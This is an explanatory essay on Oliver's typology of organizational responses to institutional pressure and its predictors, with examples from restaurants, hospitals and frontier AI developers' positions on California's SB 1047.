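# How organizations respond to institutional pressure: the typology, its predictors and the record of frontier AI developers

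## Why organizations conform to outside expectations

Institutional pressure is the force that laws, norms and expectations exert on an organization to behave in a certain way. It leads a hospital to keep its records in the form the state requires, a university to hold a graduation ceremony, and a sizeable firm to have a personnel department. Often nobody has checked whether these practices make the organization better at its work. Organization theorists have studied such conformity since the late 1970s, and at first they mostly asked why it is so common. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes*, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 1991, the management scholar Christine Oliver turned to organizations that conform only in part or not at all. The article drew on two older bodies of work, institutional theory and resource dependence theory.

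### The basic terms

In organization theory, an institution is a durable rule, norm or shared belief about how organizations ought to behave, rather than an organization such as a bank or university. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, give the example of a No Smoking sign, which has legal standing and is meant to govern conduct, whether or not people obey it. Besides regulative elements such as laws, the definition used in Scott and Davis's textbook includes normative and cultural-cognitive elements. For a restaurant, the hygiene code is regulative, and the understanding that waiters do not argue with guests is normative. The belief that a restaurant has a menu is cultural-cognitive, and it is so familiar that hardly anyone would think to call it a rule.

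Theorists do not agree on a single definition of an institution. Sminia (2024), in *Strategizing With Institutional Theory*, reviews seven variants of institutional theory and finds a different notion of institution in most of them. These notions share the idea of a regularity in what people do that they experience as real even though it is largely intangible.

A constituent is a party that exerts pressure on an organization. The restaurant's constituents include the health inspector, the cooks, the diners and perhaps the neighbors who complain about the noise.

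Legitimacy is the general perception that an organization's conduct is proper by the standards of its society. Diners rely on a restaurant's legitimacy when they eat there without asking to see the kitchen. Sminia points out that people can regard an organization as legitimate even if it never makes a profit. For example, few people think a public library should close because it loses money.

### Structures that exist because others expect them

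Before 1977, most theorists thought organizations used formal structure to coordinate work. Formal structure means the offices, departments, positions, programs and written procedures that appear in an organization's charts and manuals. These theorists reasoned that as markets grew and work became more complicated, organizations with a clear formal structure did better than those without one. But researchers who observed organizations directly kept finding that the formal structure had little to do with the work. People broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspection systems were too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure does not coordinate the work, there must be another reason organizations keep adding to it.

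Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many structures because the people around them expect it. They called the beliefs behind these expectations rationalized myths. A rationalized myth is a belief, possibly a true one, that some arrangement is the proper means to an end, and people take it for granted without asking what the arrangement achieves. For instance, once psychologists had turned personnel selection into a recognized specialty, personnel departments appeared in organizations of every sort. Meyer and Rowan also gave the example of econometric analyses. "Though no one may read, understand, or believe them," they wrote, these analyses reassure investors and customers, and when a plan fails, its managers can use them to show that they followed a prudent procedure.

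An organization that adopts the structures others expect gains legitimacy, which makes it easier to get loans, donations, staff and public funds. An organization without them can be accused of negligence, which can cost it money in insurance premiums and legal liability. Meyer and Rowan observed that a company needs No Smoking signs to ward off such accusations, whether or not it enforces the rule, and that in extreme cases the state may close a building that lacks them.

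How much an organization conforms depends on how easily outsiders can judge what it produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car and condemn it, but, as Meyer and Rowan wrote, "legal action cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate." A car maker therefore has to worry more about its product, and a school more about its credentials and curriculum. Meyer and Rowan thought these positions could change, because organizations and the people around them can redefine a product in ways that make it harder for outsiders to inspect. In their account, American schools had moved from specific training, which people judged strictly, toward vaguer services that people judged by certificates.

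The structures that outsiders expect can also interfere with an organization's work. A bus company must run its required routes even without passengers, and a mandated curriculum may not suit a school's pupils. Many organizations respond by decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy while practice departs from it. For example, a hospital can follow every accepted procedure on paper, let its doctors solve problems informally, and avoid looking closely at its cure rates.

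Decoupling depends on trust. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) argue in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that an organization whose practice departs from its policy will therefore try to avoid inspection, or at least control it. Outsiders often cooperate. Meyer and Rowan noted that accrediting agencies, boards and government departments tend to accept credentials at face value, because checking is disruptive and trust is stable. But Meyer and Rowan did not treat decoupling as mere fraud, since staff who have publicly committed to a policy may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

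### Why organizations grow alike

In 1979 Walter Powell, a new assistant professor at the Yale School of Management, noticed students in jeans and bright colors hurrying into the bathrooms before job interviews with consulting firms and coming out in white shirts and navy jackets. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes this as one reason Powell and his colleague Paul DiMaggio began to ask why organizations in the same line of work come to look so alike. Their 1983 paper, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, became the most cited article in the history of the *American Sociological Review*.

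Isomorphism is sociologists' term for the process by which organizations under the same pressures come to resemble one another. Earlier theorists proposed that organizations in similar conditions might each find the same efficient arrangement, or that competition might eliminate those that did not. DiMaggio and Powell argued that by their time the state and the professions had replaced the marketplace as the main source of pressure. They also found it paradoxical that managers make their organizations more alike through rational attempts to change them.

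Organizations come to resemble one another within what DiMaggio and Powell called an organizational field, meaning all the organizations that together make up a recognized area of life. A restaurant's field includes rival restaurants, wholesalers, customers, the health department and guidebook publishers. DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures within a field.

Coercive pressure comes from parties with power over the organization, typically the state. A law with penalties is the obvious example, but a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers also exerts coercive pressure.

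Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers cannot tell what will work, they copy organizations that seem successful. A new restaurant owner who does not know how to price wine may copy the prices at the busy restaurant across the street.

Normative pressure comes from shared ideas of what is right, and it spreads mainly through professions. Accountants who trained in similar programs bring similar views of proper bookkeeping to the firms that hire them.

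All three pressures can act on one organization at once. DiMaggio and Powell had watched consultants at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government funding it relied on. According to Harrison, the station was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. It was also exposed to the habits that spread through an industry as staff change employers and managers copy competitors in uncertain times. The consultants recommended replacing its many small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station came to look like any other broadcaster.

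There is better evidence for these pressures than for the claim that they make organizations alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson review studies in which firms copied successful and prestigious peers, and others in which professional norms influenced how large American firms adopted accounting standards. Equal employment laws led organizations to change first their structure and later their practice, although those organizations also had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. But few researchers have tested whether whole fields converge, and those who have disagree on what to measure. One study of public organizations in the United Kingdom found a high degree of isomorphism when it measured compliance with the pressure, and much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. Another study found that American college programs grew more varied over time. Organizations can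 therefore respond to the same pressure without becoming alike, which is a problem for a theory meant mainly to explain why they are similar.

### Dependence on those who control resources

The other body of work behind Oliver's article, resource dependence theory, comes from the same few years. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the theory in full in their 1978 book, *The External Control of Organizations*. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry and colleagues, 2013) describes the late 1970s as an unusually productive time for organization theory and counts resource dependence among the main results.

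Resource dependence is an organization's need for money, people, permission or supplies that others control. The theory began as a reply to economists, who, as Scott and Davis recount, explained mergers and overlapping company boards by efficiency. Resource dependence theorists thought power explained them better. In this account, one party has power over another exactly to the extent that the other depends on it. A supermarket chain that buys most of a jam maker's output, for example, has power over the jam maker. According to Pfeffer and Salancik, how strong this power is depends on how much the organization needs the resource, how freely the other party can grant or withhold it, and whether the organization can get it elsewhere.

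In this theory, giving in is one of several ways managers can handle a party that controls something the organization needs. The jam maker can accept the chain's terms on packaging and price. It can also look for other buyers, merge with a competitor so that the chain has fewer suppliers to choose from, offer someone from the chain a seat on its board, or lobby for a law against unfair buying practices.

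### How Oliver joined the two theories

On a strict reading, the early institutional work leaves an organization very little room to refuse outside expectations. Sminia says that in this branch of the theory, norms and values outside the organization determine what it does. That makes it hard to explain why, of two hospitals with the same kind of staff and under the same law, one complies and the other goes to court.

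Resource dependence theory explains the hospital that goes to court well, but it doesn't explain much of the conformity that institutional theorists had noticed. It applies when outside parties visibly control something and managers know they are bargaining. A university holds its graduation ceremony because nobody thinks of dropping it, not because a supplier threatens to withhold something.

Oliver argued that institutional theory and resource dependence theory have much in common. Both hold that outside pressures limit an organization's choices, that its survival depends on how it responds to those pressures, and that it seeks stability and legitimacy. They differ over how much choice remains. Institutional theorists had stressed habit, convention and pressures that are hard to see, while resource dependence theorists had stressed power and deliberate efforts to control what others demand.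 Oliver treated these as descriptions of different situations that the same organization might face. An organization may conform without thinking or because it benefits from conforming. It may also resist, when a demand does it more harm than good or when the party making the demand has little power over it. The article sorted these responses into five types, from acquiescence to manipulation, and proposed ten conditions that predict which one an organization will choose.

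Suppose a city asks its restaurants to print calorie counts on their menus. A chain that already prints them elsewhere will probably comply at once. For a bistro that writes a new menu every morning, the request is a nuisance, and the owner's response may depend on whether the city can fine the bistro, whether regular customers care, and whether other bistros have complied. Oliver looked to differences in circumstances like these to explain why organizations respond differently to the same pressure.

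Meyer and Rowan had already described organizations that push back, such as car makers who try to shape public opinion and legal standards to fit their own preferences. They had also listed alternatives to decoupling, including openly resisting what others expect and promising to reform later. They thought these were poor choices, since an organization that rejects the expected forms loses a source of support. But they did not work out when an organization would make such a choice anyway, and Oliver's ten conditions are an attempt to explain this.

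If institutions shape what managers can imagine doing, it is unclear how managers come to want to defy them. Theorists call this the paradox of embedded agency. Oliver does not resolve it in her article. She assumes that managers can choose at least some of the time, and examines what influences their choice.

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now face this kind of pressure from governments, their own staff and the public, who demand that they reduce, disclose or answer for the risks of their systems. Several have published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily judge how safe a model is, so these companies are probably closer to Meyer and Rowan's school than to their car maker.

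## The five responses and how to tell them apart

Oliver arranged her five responses on a scale from passive, where an organization follows a rule without being aware of it, to active, where it tries to control the people who make the rule. She divided each response into three tactics, and the table lists all fifteen under her names. The last column gives invented examples of what a restaurant might do if its city asked for calorie counts on menus.

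| Response | Tactic | What the organization does | A restaurant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Habit | Follows a norm it takes for granted | Prints the counts because its menus have always had them |
| | Imitate | Copies organizations it regards as models | Prints them because the busy restaurant across the street does |
| | Comply | Knowingly obeys | Reads the city's rule and prints them |
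| Compromise | Balance | Weighs the expectations of several constituents against each other | Prints them in small type, for the sake of diners who would rather not know |
| | Pacify | Resists a little and works to placate the other side | Leaves them off the desserts and sponsors the city's nutrition week |
| | Bargain | Seeks concessions in return for conforming | Offers to print them if the city exempts daily specials |
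| Avoidance | Conceal | Disguises its failure to conform | Prints numbers that nobody has calculated |
| | Buffer | Keeps part of its work away from outside inspection | Prints them but will not show inspectors its recipes |
| | Escape | Changes its goals, activities or location so that the demand no longer applies | Moves across the city line |
| Defiance | Dismiss | Ignores the demand | Leaves the menu as it is |
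| | Challenge | Openly contests the demand | Refuses, and takes the city to court |
| | Attack | Denounces those who make the demand | Calls the health commissioner a crank |
| Manipulation | Co-opt | Brings influential constituents into the organization | Puts the leading nutrition campaigner on its board |
| | Influence | Works to change the values or standards by which others judge it | Lobbies the council for a looser rule |
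| | Control | Gains power over its constituents | Pays for and runs the body that certifies the counts |

### From habit to control

An organization that acquiesces does what others expect of it, perhaps without much thought. Addiction treatment agencies in Ontario complied deliberately. *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings* (Novotná, Dobbins and Henderson, 2012) describes how the health ministry told every agency it funded to use the same criteria and assessment tools when admitting and discharging clients. The ministry paid to train clinicians, the agencies worked out common protocols, and clients moved more easily between services. Imitation in addiction treatment had a worse result. Programs copied the intensive, abstinence-oriented treatment of established agencies, even though researchers had found that approaches fitted to the severity of a person's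 drinking, including controlled drinking, could work.

An organization that compromises conforms only in part, and does so openly. A clinic that needs public money but wants to choose its own treatments may meet only the funder's minimum standards. Novotná and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid "biting the hand that feeds them." The clinic may also bargain by asking the funder to relax a policy. If it has several funders with conflicting requirements, it has to balance them, but the conflict also gives it some freedom in how it responds. A clinic that pacifies its funder resists on a small point and puts most of its effort into keeping the funder content.

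Avoidance is harder to see because the organization tries to escape the need to conform without open conflict. One form is concealment. A health service under pressure to adopt a new treatment can set up a committee and a task force, rewrite some job descriptions and start to use the right terminology, while staff go on as before unless someone monitors the treatment itself. The service is buffering if it alters its goals and activities slightly so that regulators have less to inspect. Similarly, the hospital in Meyer and Rowan's account avoids looking closely at its cure rates. The third form is escape, in which the service closes the program the requirement applies to.

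Defiance is open resistance to a demand. Some people who work in Canadian addiction agencies for women dispute treatments that researchers support, because the treatments do not fit their own beliefs about recovery. In Oliver's terms, they challenge the demand. Others, who are in recovery themselves, question whether researchers with no experience of addiction can identify good treatments at all. This comes close to an attack, because it targets the people behind the demand. An agency that carried on as before without arguing would be dismissing the demand.

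The standard case of manipulation is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and promoted rural development in the American South from 1933. The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the agency co-opted the region's agricultural colleges and farm organizations by giving them a part in running its agricultural program. These groups might otherwise have opposed the agency, and their support helped it survive. But they also gained enough influence to change some of its policies in their favor, including its policy on public ownership of the land around reservoirs.

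### Whether manipulation is the most active response

Oliver put manipulation at the far end of the scale because an organization that manipulates tries to change the demand itself. A defiant restaurant refuses to follow the calorie rule but doesn't try to change it, while a manipulative one tries to get a different rule or a friendlier rule-maker. Novotná and colleagues also call manipulation the most active response.

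Not everyone agrees that manipulation is the most active form of resistance. *From Resistance to Opportunity-Seeking* (Pedersen and Gwozdz, 2013) mentions a discussion of the question by Clemens and Douglas (2005). How active a response is does not determine how much it resists. A company that invites a campaigner onto its board, pays for research and meets legislators every week is very active, but it has not refused anything and may obey whatever rule results. Resistance can also be complete with hardly any activity, as when a company tells a regulator it will not obey and then does nothing more.

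Researchers who adapt the typology have drawn the lines between responses in different places. Pedersen and Gwozdz, who surveyed Nordic fashion companies about social and environmental demands, built a scale from −2 to 2. Companies score −1 if they use negotiation, manipulation or bribery to get a demand relaxed, and −2 if they try to avoid conforming altogether, for instance by lobbying against a standard. Oliver counts lobbying as a form of manipulation, her most active response, so the scale in effect splits that response between two ranks. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) groups compromise and avoidance together as partial compliance.

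It therefore seems safer to treat the five responses as kinds of conduct than as scores. A researcher who numbers them from one to five and averages them relies on an order that other researchers dispute. A company that manipulates has not necessarily behaved worse, or even resisted more, than one that defies.

### How to classify a real case

Suppose a county tells a paper mill in March to halve its discharge into the river by December. The mill's director tells the local newspaper that everyone deserves a clean river. The mill's trade association asks the state for a higher limit. The following January, the mill is discharging as much as it did a year earlier.

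The first step in classifying the mill's response is to write down the demand, who made it and when. A mill could satisfy people who wanted it to "clean up the river" but fail those who wanted it to "halve your discharge by December." Pedersen and Gwozdz describe a campaign against deforestation in the Amazon in which Greenpeace supporters sent 65,000 emails to the chief executive of the shoe company Timberland. Timberland then took steps to make the sources of its leather easier to trace. That was compliance if Greenpeace had asked for traceable leather, but at most a compromise if it had asked the company to stop buying leather from the region. The date matters too, because a filter that the mill installed a year before the county made its demand is not a response to that demand.

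The next step is to separate what the organization said, what it lobbied for and what it did. Press releases and interviews show what the mill said. Letters to officials, lobbying disclosures and the positions of its trade associations show what it lobbied for. Only measurements in the river, or someone who has been inside the mill, can show what it did.

Each of these gets its own label. The director's statement counts as acceptance of the demand. The association's request to the state is an attempt at influence, and the mill shares responsibility for it to the extent that it pays for or directs the association. The unchanged discharge is nonconformity. It counts as avoidance if the mill concealed it, for example if the director's interview led people to think that the work was under way. It counts as defiance if the mill openly dismissed the demand by publishing its discharge figures and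 carrying on.

Finally, one should record each change in response with its date. If the mill installs a filter the following June, it has complied late. A single label for the whole period would hide the delay, and a label based only on January would unfairly omit the mill's later compliance.

### Where the labels are hard to separate

Bargaining and influencing can look identical because both may consist of a letter to an official. An organization that bargains says which changes it wants and indicates that it will accept the demand if it gets them. An organization that only wants to influence the rule-maker need not offer anything. For example, a restaurant is bargaining if it offers to print calorie counts in exchange for an exemption for daily specials, but not if it only tells the city council that calorie counts are bad for tourism. Some letters do both, especially when an organization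 bargains over a law, because any concession it wins changes the rule for everyone else. It is best to give these letters both labels and say which has the better evidence.

Influencing also overlaps with challenging. A company that publicly calls a proposed law a mistake is both contesting the law and trying to change it. A useful convention is to classify the response by whether the demand already applies. Opposing a bill counts as influencing, because companies don't have to obey it yet. Once the bill is law, a company that refuses to obey it or sues to overturn it is challenging it. The convention is somewhat artificial, because a successful lawsuit also changes the rule, but without it nearly every public objection would count as both defiance and manipulation.

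Pacifying differs from concealing in that the constituent can tell that the organization has not met the demand. A clothing brand accused of using sweatshops might announce a fund for workers' housing while leaving wages alone. The brand is pacifying its critics if it admits that wages have not changed, and concealing if it presents the fund so that readers will assume wages have risen. Setting up a committee or task force can also be either one, and telling which requires comparing what the organization told people with what it knew at the time.

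The hardest of these questions is probably whether a company has consulted a critic or co-opted her. Suppose a chemical company asks an environmental campaigner to join an advisory panel. It may want her advice or her silence, or its managers may want different things. It helps to know who pays her, whether she may still criticize the company in public, whether the panel sees real data, and whether its advice has ever changed a decision. A panel whose members sign confidentiality agreements and whose advice the company has never taken looks like co-optation. But a change of policy does not prove that the company was only consulting, as the Tennessee Valley Authority found.

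### Whether outsiders can know the intent

Concealing and co-opting both seem to imply a motive, and outsiders seldom have good evidence of motives. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) add that a company may not have a single motive. Its executives do not always act in unison, and each has to make sense of the pressures on the company. The paper therefore questions the usual view of decoupling as a well-coordinated response. If nobody follows a policy, the chief executive may have planned it as a deception, or one department may have written it in good faith and another never read it.

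One answer is to use fewer categories and define them by conduct alone, so that a researcher can apply them without guessing what anyone intended. *How Professional and Market Logics ... Affect Hospital Accreditation Compliance* (da Silva and Rossoni, 2024) replaces Oliver's five responses with three. It covers four Brazilian hospitals that had sought accreditation, a voluntary certificate of quality and safety. A hospital conformed if it complied fully with the accreditation process, customized if it met the requirements in part and adapted some of them to its convenience, and did not conform if it failed to meet the minimum.

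Sorting responses only into conformity and nonconformity would lose important information. A hospital that fakes its records and one that publicly rejects the standard would both count as nonconforming, while a hospital that lobbied the accrediting body for an easier standard and then met it would count as conforming. It makes more sense to keep Oliver's categories and be strict about evidence. If two labels fit the conduct equally well and differ only in motive, both belong in the record, along with a note of what would decide between them.

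Internal documents, testimony under oath and the accounts of former staff can sometimes show which response an organization is making. Asking the organization is less reliable. Novotná and colleagues warn that employees' reports about their own workplace may not reveal whether practice has changed or whether the organization is strategically avoiding compliance, and they recommend that researchers observe organizations from the inside. Pedersen and Gwozdz's survey, in which managers chose the description that fitted their own company, calls for the same caution, because few managers are likely to tell an interviewer that their company avoids its social obligations wherever it can.

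### Organizations that do more than anyone asks

Oliver's scale runs from conformity to resistance, so it has no obvious place for a company that does more than it is asked to. Pedersen and Gwozdz proposed a new category for such companies, opportunity-seeking, by which they meant an active attempt to turn outside demands into a business advantage.

They divided the category into anticipators and definers. Anticipators foresee a requirement, perhaps from a regulator or a major customer, and conform before it arrives. Definers go well beyond existing and expected requirements, either because there are hardly any or because they think change is too slow. A clothing company that removes a chemical from its dyes because it expects a ban in two years is an anticipator. It will not have to change its factories in a hurry, and it may win customers from rivals who do. About a third of the companies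 that Pedersen and Gwozdz classified fell into the category as a whole, by the companies' own account.

The original typology does not cover a company that quietly does more than anyone has asked. Acquiescence is an odd name for this when there was no demand to acquiesce in, and manipulation fits even less well. A defender of the typology could reply that anticipators are complying early and that definers may be exercising influence, since a company that sets a higher standard can change what people expect of its competitors. This is partly right, because a company that publicizes its own high standard while asking legislators to make it compulsory is plainly both setting a standard and exercising influence.

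The gap is real, but it need not change the other labels. Opportunity-seeking describes how far a company's conduct goes beyond the demand, so one can record it alongside one of Oliver's five responses. It also requires checking whether the company did more than was demanded or only announced that it would, which Pedersen and Gwozdz's survey could not establish.

### One organization, several answers

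A company usually has more than one constituent and can respond to each differently. Oliver gave the example of an oil company that ignores the public's demand to clean up a spill to please its shareholders. This counts as both dismissing the public's demand and complying with the shareholders'. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Intermediate Conformity* argues more generally that complete defiance and complete conformity are both probably rare, because organizations face many norms at once, some of which conflict.

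Winecoff and Watkins found a case that is harder to classify when they interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 young AI companies. Many of the entrepreneurs thought the term "AI" had no precise technical meaning, and one dismissed it as a buzzword. They used it in their marketing anyway because investors and clients expected it, while inside their companies they tried to keep to scientific standards. The marketing conformed to what investors wanted but departed from the scientific norm of cautious claims, so we have to specify which demand we mean before we can classify the response.

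Pedersen and Gwozdz recognized that a company may negotiate with one constituent and conform to another, or take one issue seriously and neglect a second. For their analysis, however, they classified each company by the response it reported most often. This makes companies easier to compare statistically, but it removes variation that a reader might want to know about. A case study doesn't need this simplification, and can record the response to each demand separately without giving an overall verdict on the company.

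### A worked example: SB 1047

On February 7, 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties, be able to shut a model down, submit to outside audits and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. The bill covered any developer that did business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters.

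Wiener and the bill's other supporters in the legislature demanded that developers accept these duties as law. The bill never became law, so no company had a chance to obey or disobey it, and the record consists of what companies said and what they lobbied for.

In July, Anthropic told legislators in a letter that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wanted the state to penalize companies for catastrophes they caused, not for inadequate precautions beforehand, and it wanted the bill to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. In August, an Assembly committee made several, but not all, of these changes. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," but that the company was not certain of this.

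The July letter seems best classified as bargaining, because Anthropic tied its support to particular changes and became more favorable when it got some of them. In the August letter, Anthropic accepted the demand in words, with reservations, so that letter belongs under acquiescence. Anthropic could instead be read as exercising influence from the start, since the amendments did weaken the bill for every developer and the company had promised nothing it could not take back.

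OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, also dated August 21, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier models, partly because they concern national security. He warned that the bill would slow innovation and could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any provision of the bill. If that is correct, OpenAI was trying to influence the legislature rather than bargain with it, since it named no amendment that would have won its support. The warning about departures was part of that attempt and does not count as escape, because OpenAI itself did not leave.

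Readers disagree about what OpenAI wanted. Its preference for federal rules was not new, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. A skeptic would answer that federal rules were safe to ask for, because Congress had passed no such law and showed little sign of doing so. The skeptic could add that OpenAI did not object to state laws on principle, because within days of the letter it backed another California bill, on labeling AI-generated content. The letter counts as influence on either view. The second bill is recorded separately, as a case in which OpenAI supported the demand.

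Google and Meta also sent letters objecting to the bill. Meta argued that it would endanger open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and that it relied on standards that did not yet exist. Both companies belonged to trade groups that lobbied against the bill. All of this is influence, though someone who does not accept the convention about bills could call it a challenge, since the companies objected openly and on the merits.

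Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the bill on "delusional think-tanks." In Oliver's terms this is an attack, because it disparages the people behind the demand. It is less clear whether the attack was Meta's, since LeCun often spoke for himself on social media and the company's own letter was more restrained. Crilly and colleagues' point about executives applies here, and it is fairer to attribute the remark to LeCun alone unless there is evidence that Meta adopted it.

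Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, supported the bill. On August 26 he wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it, and said he had argued for AI regulation for more than twenty years. For xAI this is acquiescence in words. It could also be read as self-interested influence, because the law would also have bound OpenAI, a competitor that Musk was suing. But it would have bound xAI too if its models crossed the threshold, and Musk's long record of similar statements suggests he was sincere. It is hard to say more from a social media post.

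The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting mainly that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the technology's implications for national security. OpenAI got the veto it had lobbied for, but Newsom disagreed with one of its main arguments, so classifying its response as "influence" means only that it tried to affect the decision.

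## What predicts which response

Oliver expected an organization to conform to some demands and resist others, "depending on the nature and context of the pressures themselves" (quoted in *Feeling the Squeeze*, Voinea and van Kranenburg's 2018 study of multinational companies in the Netherlands). Oliver asked five questions about a demand: why those making it want the organization to conform (cause), who they are (constituents), what they want (content), how they press for it (control), and in what environment the organization has to respond (context). Each question has two predictors, each with a hypothesis about when organizations resist.

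### The ten predictors

Oliver predicted that the less legitimacy or efficiency an organization expects to gain by conforming to a demand, the more it will resist, out of self-interest. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022), a blog post on Oliver's predictors, gives pollution and health rules as examples of demands that improve social standing, and budgeting norms as examples of demands that improve economic performance. A restaurant owner, for instance, has no motive to print calorie counts on the menu if she expects a printing bill but no added trust from diners. Because both predictors concern what managers expect, an organization may resist a rule that would have helped it.

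The two predictors about constituents are multiplicity and dependence. Multiplicity is the degree to which an organization faces conflicting demands. Oliver predicted more resistance when it is high, because satisfying one constituent means disappointing another. For example, a school cannot satisfy both a ministry that wants more testing and parents who want less. The organization theorists Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos later refined this predictor by asking whether the demands conflict over goals or only over means. Dependence, which comes from resource dependence theory, is the degree to which an organization needs what a constituent controls. The more dependent the organization is, the more likely it is to conform.

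Under content, Oliver asked whether a demand is consistent with the organization's goals and how much discretion it takes away. Organizations resist demands that conflict with their goals, but they also resist losing control over their own decisions. A hospital may want fewer infections as much as the health ministry does and still object if the ministry decides how many nurses work on each ward.

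Legal coercion is the degree to which law and enforceable penalties back a demand. Oliver predicted that it makes organizations conform, because they risk penalties if they resist. Voluntary diffusion is the degree to which a practice has already spread without compulsion. She predicted that it also makes organizations conform, because people seldom question a practice they see everywhere.

*Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* disputes the voluntary diffusion hypothesis, which holds that an organization has less to fear from ignoring a practice if nobody compels it. That is true of fines, but an organization can have other reasons to go along. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) asked why a growing number of American employers gave their nonunion staff due process protections when neither the government nor a union directly required it. Edelman's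 explanation was that law influences how employers govern their staff even where it does not command them. If so, coercion and diffusion are harder to separate than they appear on Oliver's list, since a practice may spread "voluntarily" among organizations that are all paying attention to the law.

The last two predictors concern an organization's environment. Oliver predicted that organizations conform more when they are uncertain about the future, because they seek stability by copying others. She also predicted that they conform more when interconnectedness is high, meaning that organizations in a field have many ties through which norms can spread. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* suggests that interconnectedness explains much of the conformity among organizations during the COVID-19 pandemic, and raises the possibility that a high degree of it could make many of the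 other predictors irrelevant. This is a conjecture, but it raises the question of how much each predictor matters.

### The prediction table

Oliver also worked out how likely each of the five responses is when a given predictor is high, as the table below shows. For example, "low" in the cell for legal coercion and defiance means that organizations seldom defy a demand that the law strongly enforces.

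| Predictor, when high | Acquiescence | Compromise | Avoidance | Defiance | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in legitimacy | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Gain in efficiency | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Multiplicity | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Dependence | High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Consistency with goals | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Loss of discretion | Low | Moderate | High | High | High |
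| Legal coercion | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Voluntary diffusion | High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Uncertainty | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| Interconnectedness | High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |

The hypotheses distinguish only between conformity and resistance. The table's outer columns follow from them fairly directly, but the middle columns depend more on judgment, so a "moderate" there deserves little weight.

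Some predictors narrow the likely responses much more than others. Legal coercion makes acquiescence more likely and defiance and manipulation less likely, with compromise and avoidance in between. Multiplicity makes every response except acquiescence more likely, so someone who knows only that a company faces conflicting demands can predict that it will not simply comply, but not whether it will negotiate, hide, refuse or lobby.

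Defiance and manipulation have the same entry in every row, so the table can't be used to predict which of the two a company will choose. Oliver treats them as different responses: taking a regulator to court is defiance, while putting the regulator's former head on the company's board is manipulation. The choice probably depends on what the company is able to do. For example, a company without allies in the legislature may sue because it has no better option.

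### An example with numbers

Suppose a state safety regulator asks a company that maintains elevators for quarterly reports on breakdowns, trapped passengers and injuries. Each predictor scores +1 if it favors conformity and −1 if it favors resistance.

| Predictor | The company's situation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in legitimacy | Building owners would think better of a company that reports | +1 |
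| Gain in efficiency | The company already keeps a fault log, so the reports only add paperwork | −1 |
| Multiplicity | Low: nobody objects to the reports | +1 |
| Dependence | High: the regulator licenses the company's mechanics | +1 |
| Consistency with goals | High: the company also wants fewer accidents | +1 |
| Loss of discretion | High: the regulator would decide what counts as an incident | −1 |
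| Legal coercion | Low: no law requires the reports | −1 |
| Voluntary diffusion | Low: few competitors send such reports | −1 |
| Uncertainty | High: nobody can tell how safety rules will develop | +1 |
| Interconnectedness | High: the trade association meets monthly and mechanics often change employers | +1 |

The total is +2, which leans slightly toward conformity. If the legislature makes the reports compulsory and the regulator fines companies that fail to send them, legal coercion changes to +1 and the total rises to +4. If the reports stay voluntary but the largest building owners insist on contracts that keep incidents confidential, multiplicity changes to −1 and the total falls to 0. If the reports become compulsory, with fines, and the owners also insist on confidentiality, the total is +2 again.

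But the company used to face a polite request that nobody opposed, and now it has a legal duty that its best customers want it to break. A single total doesn't show this difference because it measures only the balance between conformity and resistance.

Scoring each response separately shows the difference. When a predictor is high, a response gets 2 points for "high" in Oliver's table, 1 for "moderate" and 0 for "low." When the predictor is low, the scoring is reversed, so "low" gets 2 points and "high" gets 0. This reversal is an extra assumption, though it fits Oliver's reasoning.

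| Situation | Total | Acquiescence | Compromise | Avoidance | Defiance | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request, no conflict | +2 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Law, no conflict | +4 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Request, conflict | 0 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Law, conflict | +2 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 8 |

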